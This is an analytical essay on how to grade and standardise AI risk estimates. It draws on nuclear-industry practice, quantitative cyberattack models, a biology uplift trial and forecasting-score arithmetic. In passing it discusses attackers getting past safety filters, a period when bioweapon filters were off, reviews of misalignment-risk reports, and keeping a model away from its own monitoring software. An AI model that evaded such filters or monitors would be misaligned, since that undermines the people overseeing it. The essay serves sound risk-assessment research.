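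| **Uncertainty** | A broad band, or 100% as an upper bound | A statistical interval, plus an allowance for new methods of attack | The same, plus a list of events that would make the estimate out of date |
| **Review** | A colleague checks that the record is complete | Staff who did not build the filter repeat the analysis | Outside experts see the data and publish their objections |
| **Decisions it could support** | What to test next; a release that would be acceptable even with no filter | Choosing between filters; a limited release to vetted users | A claim that total risk is below a threshold, if the other important inputs are equally good |

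A developer with no data could enter 100% at Grade 1. This is a bounding estimate, which only has to be safely above the true value. If the total risk would be acceptable even without a filter, the developer doesn't need a more precise estimate.

Suppose that at Grade 2, 60 testers attack the filter and 3 get through. The best estimate of the success rate is 5%, but the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 14%. Even if none had succeeded, the developer could not enter zero, because the 95% upper limit would still be about 5%. These figures hold only if real attackers resemble the testers, so the analyst needs to add an allowance for new methods.

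Tests of a filter don't cover the times when it is off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported an eleven-month gap of this kind, which Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. If 2% of attackers reach a model by an unfiltered route, and the filter misses 5% of the rest, the overall failure rate is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 6.9%. If attackers learn of the unfiltered route, the rate could approach 100%.

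Grade 3 would require far more testing. Suppose that a second filter, tested alone, misses 10% of attackers, but misses 40% of those who have already beaten the first. Then 2% of attackers beat both, rather than the 0.5% expected if the filters failed independently. To measure that 40%, the developer has to observe people who beat the first filter, and it would need about 400 testers to find even 20. The result would also go out of date. Jackson and colleagues report that their workshop participants preferred to update risk models after substantive changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI model, rather than only at fixed intervals.

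### Whether the benefits need numbers or grades

Much of this case doesn't depend on numbers. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its filters in a report that rated the risk of misalignment in words. Outside reviewers have also found weaknesses in such reports without needing probabilities. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. However, it considered several of the supporting claims weak, and said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was more critical, finding that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

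METR needed Anthropic's reasoning and some unpublished material to do this, but it didn't need rigor grades. Likewise, Casper and colleagues would require developers to assess risks but not to calculate probabilities. Tokson's point that governments can act on risks they can't quantify even counts against a quantitative standard, since it implies they could regulate without one.

Numbers are useful when people need to combine or compare risks. In its August report, Anthropic broke the expected harm from misalignment into several terms and rated most of their factors as "low", "very low" or "somewhat low", which nobody can multiply together. Koessler and colleagues note that with a common unit, such as expected deaths, a company can compare cyberattacks with biological attacks and spend its safety budget consistently. They also think companies may set limits that are too strict if they ask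 only whether a capability could cause harm, and not how likely the harm is. Estimates could justify loosening a rule as well as tightening it.

Grades on a common scale would make reviewers' verdicts comparable, if graders applied the scale consistently. METR's two verdicts show that one argument was stronger than the other, but a regulator has to read both reviews to find that out, and another reviewer might describe the same defect differently. Documentation and outside review would bring most of the benefits without grades, so the case for requiring them is considerably stronger than the case for grades.

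### Whether a low grade would pass for approval

Two recent proposals for rating audits of AI systems show that the name of the bottom grade matters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels, ranked by the auditors' confidence in their conclusion. At the lowest level, called "limited assurance", auditors typically spend a few weeks on one system, with little access to non-public information. At the next, they spend months, interview staff and read extensive internal documents. A developer could truthfully announce that it had received limited assurance, and many people would overlook the word "limited".

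*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) gives its lowest rating when auditors did not have enough access to judge, a result no developer would advertise. It also caps the overall rating at that of the worst stage of the system's life cycle. If a standard for risk models copied this rule, however, almost every model of an AI catastrophe would get the lowest rating because of its weakest input. Grading each requirement separately, as American nuclear engineers do, avoids this but leaves the reader with many grades to interpret.

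A standard could also attach a consequence to a low grade. If the evidence for the filter reached only Grade 1, analysts would have to assume a failure rate of 100%. Suppose that 10 serious attackers a year try to use the system and that each would do $50 million of damage if the filter failed. The expected damage is $25 million a year with a well-supported failure rate of 5%, but $500 million with the default of 100%. Because poor evidence would make a system appear more dangerous, its developer would have a reason to collect better evidence.

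This works for the filter because 100% is a usable upper bound. For catastrophes that nobody has thought of, the only safe upper bound is also 100%, but using it would stop every release. Analysts would have to leave that line blank and state that the total excludes it. A developer could still quote the total without that caveat.

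## Positions between the two

A risk estimate can be too weak to settle whether a company should release a model but still good enough to help the company choose which abilities to test for. Several researchers start from some version of this idea, accepting part of the objection, most often that it is too early to base decisions on the numbers, but still looking for ways to use risk models.

### Estimates as one input among several

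Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, to give their decisions a principled basis, and use them to help set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a company must add safeguards. They recommend relying mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model, because nobody can yet estimate risk reliably. A model's abilities are easier to test, though they are only a proxy for the risk that matters.

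Suppose a company will accept at most a 0.1% chance per year that criminals using its model carry out a billion-dollar cyberattack. Its risk model gives 0.02% for an AI model that can exploit only published software flaws, and 0.5% for one that can find new flaws by itself. The company therefore makes finding new flaws its capability threshold. Its testers then check for that ability, and nobody has to re-estimate the risk before each release. The threshold can also stay the same even if the estimates are quite wrong. If each is off by a factor of four, the lower one is still at most 0.08% and the higher one at least 0.125%. If they are off by a factor of ten, the threshold may be in the wrong place, and the company's tests would not reveal it.

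Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to "inform, but not determine" where companies set capability thresholds. They would also let a company compare a risk estimate directly with a risk threshold before a release, as long as the comparison didn't determine the decision, and would give it more weight if estimates improved. They think companies can already make risk estimates and encourage them to start experimenting with risk thresholds now, but think it is too early for estimates to settle decisions.

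The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has long worked in a similar way. Its 1979 rules allowed staff to compare risks but not to rely on totals. The NRC's *An Approach for Determining the Technical Adequacy of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results* (2004) describes risk information as "one element" of a decision. Officials weigh it together with traditional engineering analysis.

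This approach gives up predictability, because a company can approve a model whose estimated risk is over the limit by citing other considerations, without saying how much the estimate counted. Narayanan and Kapoor could add that the company has only moved the guess to a less visible place. In the example, testers report a plain fact about whether the model finds new flaws, but the public may never learn that the threshold depends on a figure of 0.5% that nobody could check. Collman and colleagues would object that capability thresholds cover only the abilities somebody thought of. Publishing the risk model behind each capability threshold, with a grade, would largely address the concern about visibility but would do much less to address Collman and colleagues' objection.

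### Fixed rules for the worst outcomes

Engineers can also set deterministic requirements, which are fixed conditions a system must meet whatever the probabilities are. For the plant whose two safeguards share a power supply, a regulator could require that no single failure disable both. An inspector could see from the wiring that the plant breaks this rule, even if the analyst had missed the shared cause. But a plant can satisfy the rule and still be dangerous, because two separate power supplies may each fail often.

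In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. They found that all five combine deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilities for the broader range of risks, and they propose the same for AI. In one arrangement they outline, regulators require developers to build risk models that account for dependence between events, and independent experts audit the models. Regulators then compare the results with thresholds set in advance before certifying a system for release. This gives the results a more direct role in release decisions than Koessler and colleagues would allow at present.

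Touzet and colleagues therefore accept little of the claim that probabilities are premature. But in their scheme even a good estimate, now or later, would not be enough for the worst outcomes. The scheme also calls for guarantees against those outcomes, and nobody can yet supply them. Developers produce an AI model by optimization and can't fully explain how it works, whereas engineers design a plant from parts they understand. Touzet and colleagues want more research on AI systems that people can prove safe.

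Until that research succeeds, regulators could forbid conditions instead of outcomes. Nobody can prove that a model will never help anyone make a biological weapon, but a developer can much more easily show that a model has no access to the software that monitors it. Denying that access closes only one route to harm.

A drawback of a fixed rule is that a developer can't argue that large benefits justify even a tiny risk of the forbidden outcome. Someone also has to decide which outcomes to forbid. If the line is 1,000 deaths, a developer must guarantee that an accident that would kill 1,100 people won't happen, but only has to estimate the risk of one that would kill 900.

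Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably dislike this more than a risk threshold, because a developer who couldn't supply the guarantee couldn't release the system at all, over a danger that reasonable people dispute. Collman and colleagues, who already think continued development is reckless, might welcome that result. Supporters of graded standards lose little, since regulators would still need to know how rigorous the remaining estimates were.

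### Arguments that a system is safe

A safety case is a developer's structured argument, based on evidence about its system, that the risk is acceptable for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the method formally began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

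A safety case can include probabilities but doesn't have to. A developer might argue that its model can't help with serious cyberattacks because skilled testers tried for weeks to get useful help and failed. Even someone who thinks it is too early to estimate AI risk could accept that argument. Once a later model can help, the developer has to argue that its filter stops attackers. If the filter misses 5% of them, a reviewer must decide whether that is safe enough. That depends on how many attackers there are and how much damage each could do, so the safety case now needs a risk model. Touzet and colleagues hold that risk models should feed into safety cases and that safety cases can't replace them, because a safety case doesn't aim to cover every scenario or to estimate how likely and severe the harm is.

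Feakins and colleagues favor safety cases but think that AI researchers have adopted the term without much of the method. AI developers tend to write the safety argument after the model is finished, and it amounts to saying that they looked for problems and found none. By contrast, an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and testing is only one step among many. Feakins and colleagues found that one published template gave evidence for the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

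They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has complained that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence from the start of development until the system is retired. Another proposed remedy is that regulators also read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that safety authorities such as the British Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases.

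Besides calling standards premature, they criticize a proposal to turn safety arguments into hard standards, because safety cases come from a style of regulation that sets goals and lets companies show how they have met them. This objection applies to rigid rules at any time, but it has less force against a standard that grades the risk model inside a safety case and leaves the choice of method to the developer.

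Safety cases make developers harder to compare, because two companies may argue in quite different ways and a regulator can't add up or rank arguments as easily as estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor still have some reason to like the method, since a government that relies on a safety case has reasons it can give the public. But they also doubt that anyone can reliably assess AI risks before deployment, as a safety case for a release tries to do. People who want numbers can reply that "safe enough" implies a threshold, and that a developer who doesn't state it is relying on an unstated estimate.

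### Standards issued for trial use

A standards body can also publish a draft standard, let people use it for a few years and then revise it. On this view, it is too early for a final standard, but using a provisional one is the way to find out what the final one should require. American nuclear engineers have done this repeatedly.

*Standards Committee Report of Activities 2024* (Murdoch and Schroeder, 2024) describes the American Nuclear Society's procedure for standards. A working group writes a draft, and a committee representing a balance of interests votes on it while the public has 45 or 60 days to comment. The group's chair must answer the comments, and a committee member who still votes no can have their reasons sent to the whole committee. To issue a draft for trial use, the committee holds an extra vote without public review, and the society's Standards Board must also approve.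 After the trial, the group revises the draft and puts it through the full procedure.

The risk assessment standard for reactors at low power or shut down shows how slow standard-setting can be. A reactor that is shut down still gives off heat, and its condition keeps changing as workers refuel and repair it. Wakefield (2018), who chaired the writing group, recounts the standard's history in *2018 Status of “Requirements for Low Power and Shutdown Probabilistic Risk Assessment”*. The project won approval in October 2003, but ballots in 2005, 2008, 2009 and 2013 failed to produce a consensus. After the 2008 ballot, the group's volunteers answered more than 1,000 comments. Wakefield reports that the number seemed partly to reflect disagreement among specialists about whether they needed the standard and what it should cover.

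The committee approved a draft of the American Nuclear Society's *Requirements for Low Power and Shutdown Probabilistic Risk Assessment* for trial use in 2014 and published it in March 2015. A notice in the document limited the trial to 36 months unless the committee extended it. The committee extended it to December 2018, partly because the main standard, for reactors at full power, was also under revision and the two had to match.

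By September 2018 the trial had produced 130 comments, some of which identified gaps in the data and methods. Most of the data on equipment failures came from reactors at full power, and there was little evidence that it applied to a reactor that was shut down. Analysts also had no accepted method for estimating how often human errors start an accident during a shutdown. More than half the comments concerned a part of the standard for qualitative assessments. One unsolved problem there was how to combine ratings for several safety functions into one conclusion. Anthropic's ratings of "low" and "very low" have the same problem.

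The draft was still in trial use after the trial's expected end in 2018, with a new ballot scheduled for 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Standards Committee Report of Activities 2025* (2025). A companion standard, on how radioactive material escapes after an accident damages the fuel, began its trial in January 2015 and became a full standard in 2024, according to the society's *ANS issues standard for nuclear power plant applications* (2024). A nine-year trial would be of little use for AI, because developers replace their leading models within months.

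The NRC ran a much quicker trial. In February 2004 it issued its guide for judging whether a plant's PRA is adequate for a regulatory decision, and said the remaining technical issues were best resolved by testing the guide on real applications. The guide contained no final staff positions, so the NRC could change it freely. Between June 2004 and March 2005, reviewers spent a week at each of five plants that wanted to change their licenses on the basis of a PRA. They graded the PRA against each requirement of the main nuclear standard without consulting the plant's own grades, then compared their grades with the plant's.

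Tschiltz (2005), in *Results of the Regulatory Guide (RG) 1.200 Implementation Pilot Program*, reported that the grades generally agreed and that the guide needed no specific changes. Where grades differed, the cause was often missing documentation or a different reading of a requirement. But none of the five plants had adequately addressed its key uncertainties and assumptions. One plant applied the guide's definition of a key uncertainty literally and produced a list that included minor matters and left out important ones. Most plants said they had used no expert judgment, although the reviewers could see that analysts had relied on it throughout. Less than three years after the trial began, the NRC issued a revised guide, *An Approach for Determining the Technical Adequacy of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results* (2007), which incorporated lessons from the five applications.

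An AI trial could copy this design. Five developers would each submit one risk model, outside reviewers would grade each model without seeing the developer's own grades, and the organizers would publish the requirements that no developer met. The trial could begin without a long record of AI accidents. The NRC's *Endorsement of ASME/ANS RA-S-1.4 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Standard* describes another trial guide, which the NRC issued in 2022 for advanced reactors whose vendors are only now beginning to seek licenses.

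A trial standard has less authority than a final one, and a developer who pays for an analysis may find that the requirements change a year later. Critics can also point out that the NRC's reviewers checked whether people agreed on the grades, not whether the accident frequencies were right, and graders can agree about a risk model that is wrong. A draft can also stay in use for a decade without reaching consensus, while developers advertise the grades they received under it. Supporters of standards might regret waiting for a final standard, but they would learn whether independent graders can agree about AI risk models, which they can now only assume.

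## What AI risk estimates rest on

The numbers in an AI risk model vary widely in how well evidence supports them. Some come from incident records or experiments, and others from one specialist's guess. If all the important numbers were guesses, a standard would have little to grade. So it matters where each number comes from and how far errors in the poorly supported ones distort the overall estimate.

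### From test scores to damage

The most detailed published method comes from researchers led by SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes six steps that produce a figure such as the probability that annual damage exceeds a given sum.

The modelers begin by choosing scenarios. Each combines a type of attacker, a target and a means of attack, and their categories for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations. They drop the implausible ones, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded military target, and favor those that have been common in the past or that AI seems likely to change. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios. In one, a gang of about ten criminals breaks into a small or medium-sized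 company through a flaw in its web software, copies its data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom.

For each scenario, they then estimate annual damage as

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

The chance of success is itself a product. The team uses MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog that sorts what intruders do into 14 tactics, such as gaining access or moving between machines. An attack succeeds only if every tactic in the scenario succeeds. Experts estimate the chance of each tactic succeeding assuming the previous one worked, which captures much of the dependence between them. Suppose half of all gangs are skilled and succeed at any tactic 90% of the time, while the rest succeed 10% of the time. On average, a gang has a 36.5% chance of succeeding at three tactics in a row. Multiplying the average chances for each tactic would give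 only 12.5%, while conditioning each tactic on the previous one would give 33.6%.

The third step is to estimate the baseline, the damage attackers would do without useful AI. The team bases this estimate on incident reports, government agencies, security companies and case studies, and a specialist reviews each scenario. To test whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one specialist, who objected to all three. But review can't fill gaps in the records. Attackers reveal little about their failures, and victims can report only the attacks they detect.

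To account for AI, the team uses two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses 40 real software flaws from programs that pay people to find them. The team orders the tasks by difficulty and selects five from each benchmark. It then asks experts to suppose that a given task is the hardest an AI model can reliably solve, and to estimate the chance that a gang with full access to that model completes a given step of the attack. The answers form a curve that relates test score to probability. Analysts can use this curve to estimate a new model's risk without consulting the experts again, until a model solves every task and its score reaches the end of the curve.

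The fifth step, drawing that curve, depends on expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities from people who know the subject. Each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their degree of confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts then meet to discuss their reasons, and each separately gives a second set of estimates. For the ransomware scenario, each expert estimated ten inputs at five levels of difficulty, for a total of 50 estimates per round.

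Finally, a computer combines the estimates by simulation. It picks an expert at random, draws a value for each input from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. After many repetitions, the results show how likely each level of damage is if the experts' beliefs are right. Drawing all the values in each repetition from the same expert changes the result. If one expert gives 10% for each of two steps and another gives 40% for each, the products are 1% and 16%, which average 8.5%. Averaging the experts' answers for each step before multiplying would give 6.25% and hide that one expert is consistently more worried.

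Historical data support the baseline, and benchmarks measure the AI model, but only judgment connects the benchmark results to the baseline. Touzet and colleagues, who include many of the same researchers, list "validated mappings from lab capability evaluations to real-world risk" among tasks for future work.

### How errors multiply

Suppose an attack has five steps, and the best estimate for each is a 20% chance of success. Analysts are 90% sure that the true chance for each step is between 10% and 40%, a factor of 2 either way. The chance of completing all five steps is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%.

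If the errors are independent, some estimates will be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. If the errors also have a bell-shaped distribution on a logarithmic scale, the combined error on that scale grows with the square root of their number. The product is then right to within a factor of 2^√5, or about 4.7, and the 90% range runs from 0.007% to 0.15%. If the errors all move together, nothing cancels, so the factor is 2⁵, or 32, and the range runs from 0.001% to 1%. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the factor is about 15.

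If an expert misjudges how hard it is to steal a password, that error is probably independent of errors in other steps. But if testers failed to bring out an AI model's full ability, its benchmark score is too low, and so is the estimate for every step that depends on the score. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility to matter more than any other input once analysts include it, but they currently treat the scores as accurate. They also leave out any link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although easier attacks would presumably attract more people.

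The other parts of the formula also add error. Suppose analysts know the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per success each to within a factor of 5. If the errors are independent, the total is right to within a factor of about 24. Even knowing all five probabilities exactly would reduce that only to 16. Similarly, in the nine cyberattack models, all four parts of the formula contributed about equally to the uncertainty.

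Dividing an attack into more steps doesn't necessarily improve a risk estimate. Experts find narrow questions easier, and narrow steps are easier to match to a benchmark. But Murray and colleagues point out that an expert who estimates only the overall chance that a government's hackers will get in can draw on knowledge of routes that a detailed model omits. Experts may also imagine different mechanisms for the same narrow step, so their combined answers describe no attack that could happen.

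### What the nine cyberattack models showed

In seven of the nine scenarios, AI as capable as the best systems of October 2025 raised the estimated damage above the baseline. AI that could solve every benchmark task raised the estimate considerably further. The team found no general pattern in whether amateurs or professionals gained more from AI.

Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one of the nine scenarios, the ransomware attack on a smaller company. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, answered the questions in the role of five specialists with different backgrounds, and one human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

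The team also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario for comparison. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when quantities are multiplied, so three estimates that are each 70% lower make the product 37 times lower. Murray and colleagues report that the human estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one, and nobody knows which group was closer to the truth.

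The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the human experts did, but this may be because one AI model played all five and they shared its errors. They also sometimes gave a lower risk for a harder task, which makes no sense when the AI model being assessed can solve all the easier tasks too. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that the best models then available apparently forecast real-world events better than a human crowd but significantly worse than expert forecasters. Newer models may have closed that gap, but even a good general forecasting record wouldn't show that they can estimate the risk of ransomware attacks from benchmark scores.

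Two of the stranger results illustrate how much the method matters. In the scenarios of espionage by a government and ransomware against a large company, AI of October 2025 appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts partly explained this by suggesting that AI tools would get in skilled attackers' way. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, and this alone can lower the average. For quantities, the team fits a distribution with the mean

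(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

Suppose the baseline damage is between $1 million and $21 million, and most likely $2 million. The mean is $5 million. If an expert thinks AI raises the most likely figure to $3 million but gives a range of only $1 million to $5 million, the mean falls to $3 million. The estimated risk drops by 40% even though the expert's most likely figure is half again as high as the baseline's.

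The other odd result concerns phishing, in which criminals trick people with fraudulent messages. This scenario had the largest estimated increase in risk from current AI, yet neither benchmark tests whether a model can deceive people. The simulated experts' reasoning relied on general knowledge that AI writes good personalized emails. That reasoning may well be right, but the benchmark score contributed little to the estimate.

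The human experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew as the assumed AI model became more capable. One expert's estimate with AI was only a third of the baseline, which the expert had apparently overlooked. Another gave identical answers for every level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average, as they arguably should. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38, so a wide range from one expert may reflect no more doubt than a narrow range from another.

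The intervals published for the total cover only the middle half of the simulated outcomes, so they look narrower than the 90% ranges many readers expect. For example, the five-step product that was right to within a factor of 4.7 at 90% confidence would have a middle half within a factor of only 1.9. In the human experts' results, a few very large outcomes pulled the mean increase in risk above this middle half, so more than three-quarters of the outcomes were below the mean. The intervals generally widened as the assumed AI ability rose.

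These intervals cover only the uncertainty that experts expressed about the inputs. The models leave out attack routes that nobody listed and probably understate damage from rare extreme attacks, which lowers the totals. They also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI model and that defenders don't respond, which raises the totals. The totals are therefore neither upper nor lower bounds.

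The team's paper on the method says analysts can use it to make overall claims "with high confidence". Its paper on cyberattacks is more cautious, recommending against using the exact numbers for decisions for now and offering them for comparing risks and locating disagreements. The evidence fits this more cautious position much better.

### One input under test

Experiments can replace some of this judgment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, access to a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the companies' safety filters, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked alone on tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic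 sequence.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A trial with so few successes would have only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, so this result doesn't show that AI was useless. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate stages that the researchers tracked. After pooling results across tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

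A model of biological attacks might multiply the number of people who attempt one by their chances of obtaining a laboratory and materials, completing the laboratory work and releasing the agent, and then by the number of deaths a successful attack would cause. The trial informs one of these inputs, the chance that a novice completes the laboratory work, and in particular how much AI changes that chance. The organizers supplied the laboratory and materials, so the trial provides no evidence on whether AI helps people obtain them. Participants also didn't have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. The trial's result doesn't apply to trained biologists, who can ask better questions and recognize bad answers.

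Even for that one input, the interval extends almost a factor of 2 on either side of the estimate. It took eight weeks and 153 people to estimate one step with the precision that the earlier example assumed for all five.

Analysts could easily choose a different number. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet. Using 4.16 instead of 1.4 for the laboratory work would roughly triple the total. A grader could catch this by checking whether the evidence comes from the same kind of task that the input describes.

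The trial also gives reason for caution about relying on benchmarks. One of its organizers, writing for METR (2026), notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Many participants still struggled despite having access to o3. Models often gave them incorrect genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because AI has improved a great deal since then and people have had more practice with it.

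The trial also tested expert elicitation, because people had predicted its results. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. They forecast that 27% of people with AI and 12% of people without it would complete the core tasks. The actual figure with AI was 5.2%, so the forecast was about five times too high, and chance can't plausibly explain the difference. The trial was a less decisive test of the predicted effect of AI. The forecast implied that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely, which is just inside the trial's 95% interval for the core tasks (0.24 to 2.62). Elicited estimates might therefore be more trustworthy for ratios than for absolute rates, but one trial can't establish this.

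### Testing forecasters of rare events

Forecasters disagree far more about extinction, and no trial can correct their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in late 2022 in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* recounts that the AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3%. The middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%, a 48-fold range. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less. The organizers reported that few participants changed their minds. These estimates are four years old. The more recent elicitations on ransomware and laboratory skills concern single inputs or scenarios, some of which researchers can check.

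To show that a forecaster's record can't settle such disagreements, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G. F always reports an event's true probability. G does the same, except that G never reports less than 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate how many forecasts F would need to have a 95% chance of outscoring G.

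The log score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, so higher is better. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If G's minimum forecast is ε, here 0.01, F's average advantage per forecast is on the order of ε² for the log score and ε³ for the Brier score. The variance due to luck is far larger, about 0.1 for each score. F's advantage is therefore distinguishable from luck only after F and G make on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts (100 million) under the log score, or 1/ε⁶ (a trillion) under the Brier score.

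This assumes that F and G answer different questions. Luck on ordinary questions, such as who wins an election, then outweighs F's small advantage. If they answer the same questions, that luck cancels, because they give the same forecast on 99% of them and so get the same score. Their scores differ only on events with a true probability *p* below ε.

Under the log score, F gains about ε − *p* on G when such an event doesn't happen, and loses ln(ε/*p*) when it does. If *p* is 0.1%, F gains 0.009 nearly every time and loses 2.3 once in a thousand, for an average gain of about 0.007. The average over all values of *p*, including the 99% of questions where the gain is zero, is ε²/4. Under the Brier score, F's average gain on one of these events is (ε − *p*)², and the average over all questions is ε³/3. For F to have a 95% chance of being ahead, the average gain must be 1.645 standard errors above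 zero, so the number of questions needed is 1.645² × variance ÷ (average gain)².

| Both forecasters answer the same questions | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain per question | ε²/4 | ε³/3 |
| Variance of the gain | ε²/4 | ε⁴/3 |
| Questions needed | 10.8/ε² | 8.1/ε² |
| Questions needed when ε = 0.01 | about 108,000 | about 81,000 |

These results are approximate, because only about five of the events that separate F from G would happen in a set of 100,000 questions. But they are about a thousand times lower than the original figure for the log score and ten million times lower for the Brier score.

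A hundred thousand questions is still too many for one person, but organizers could cut the number to about 1,000 by asking only about events to which F gives less than 1%. A larger exaggeration would be even easier to expose. If G gives 1% to each of 300 independent events that are really one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. If G were right, the chance of none happening would be only 5%.

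Systematic overestimation of rare risks can be detected if forecasters all answer the same well-chosen questions about events that are rare individually but common in total, such as whether a given company will report a data breach this month. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore overstate the problem when they call such overestimation "empirically undetectable". Organizers could test the people who supply inputs to a cyberattack model this way. The test would become impractical for much lower probabilities, since exposing a forecaster who never gives a probability below 1 in 10,000 would take about 100,000 carefully chosen questions. Narayanan and Kapoor separately argue that skill at ordinary forecasts doesn't carry over to extinction. The possibility of such tests doesn't answer that argument, and the case against extinction forecasts has to rest on it.

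### Which inputs analysts can check

Analysts can already check several inputs to a cyberattack model. Other people can repeat a benchmark test, although a low score may mean only that the testers didn't bring out the AI model's full ability. Trials can measure how much AI helps novices or ordinary professionals with a particular step, and Murray and colleagues want to publish predictions for such trials before they begin. That would directly test the curve used to convert benchmark scores into probabilities, and a few failed predictions would show that the curve was wrong. But each trial covers only the AI models of its time, so developers would have to keep paying for new trials.

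For common attacks, analysts can also compare a model's predictions with what security companies observe. One of the ransomware models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each gang will carry out substantially more attacks that both steal and encrypt data. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice. If AI reached that level and these attacks did not increase, that would be evidence against the model. An increase would be weaker evidence for it, because AI, defenses and criminals' habits all change at once, and nobody can observe how many attacks there would have been without AI.

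Agreement between methods is a weaker check. The team found that switching between two comparable benchmarks as the starting point changed its simulated experts' answers by at most 3.6 percentage points. Those answers are consistent, but they could still be wrong. Human and simulated experts could also agree on a wrong probability.

Even a well-funded developer can't currently check some other inputs well. Researchers can't run a realistic trial in which a government's best hackers attack a defense ministry with and without AI. They can't observe how many people would attempt a biological attack if it became easier, and the near absence of such attacks in recent years only puts a limit on the past rate. They also have to rely on judgment to estimate the damage from an unprecedented catastrophe and the abilities of future AI models. A standard that graded each input separately could give a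 well-tested laboratory step a high grade and these inputs the lowest. But the total estimate for the worst risks depends on several of these inputs at once, and they are the ones a developer could most easily skew.

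## Do stated numbers hide uncertainty or expose it?

A computer can combine a dozen guesses into an expected loss of $413.7 million a year, and critics worry that readers will mistake such a figure for a measurement. But a developer who won't give a number has to describe the risk in words, which can also mislead.

### How a guess comes to look like a measurement

False precision tends to build up as a figure passes from person to person. An expert who is asked for a probability turns a vague worry into "10%", with caveats about the time period and the assumptions. People who repeat the figure leave out the caveats, and readers then assume that the number came from data.

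In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reported that this was a personal estimate and that Hubinger considered current models low-risk. The CBS News headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), omits both the time frame and Hubinger's view of current models. The word "could" also makes it unclear whether 10% is the chance that AI kills everyone or the chance that it becomes able to.

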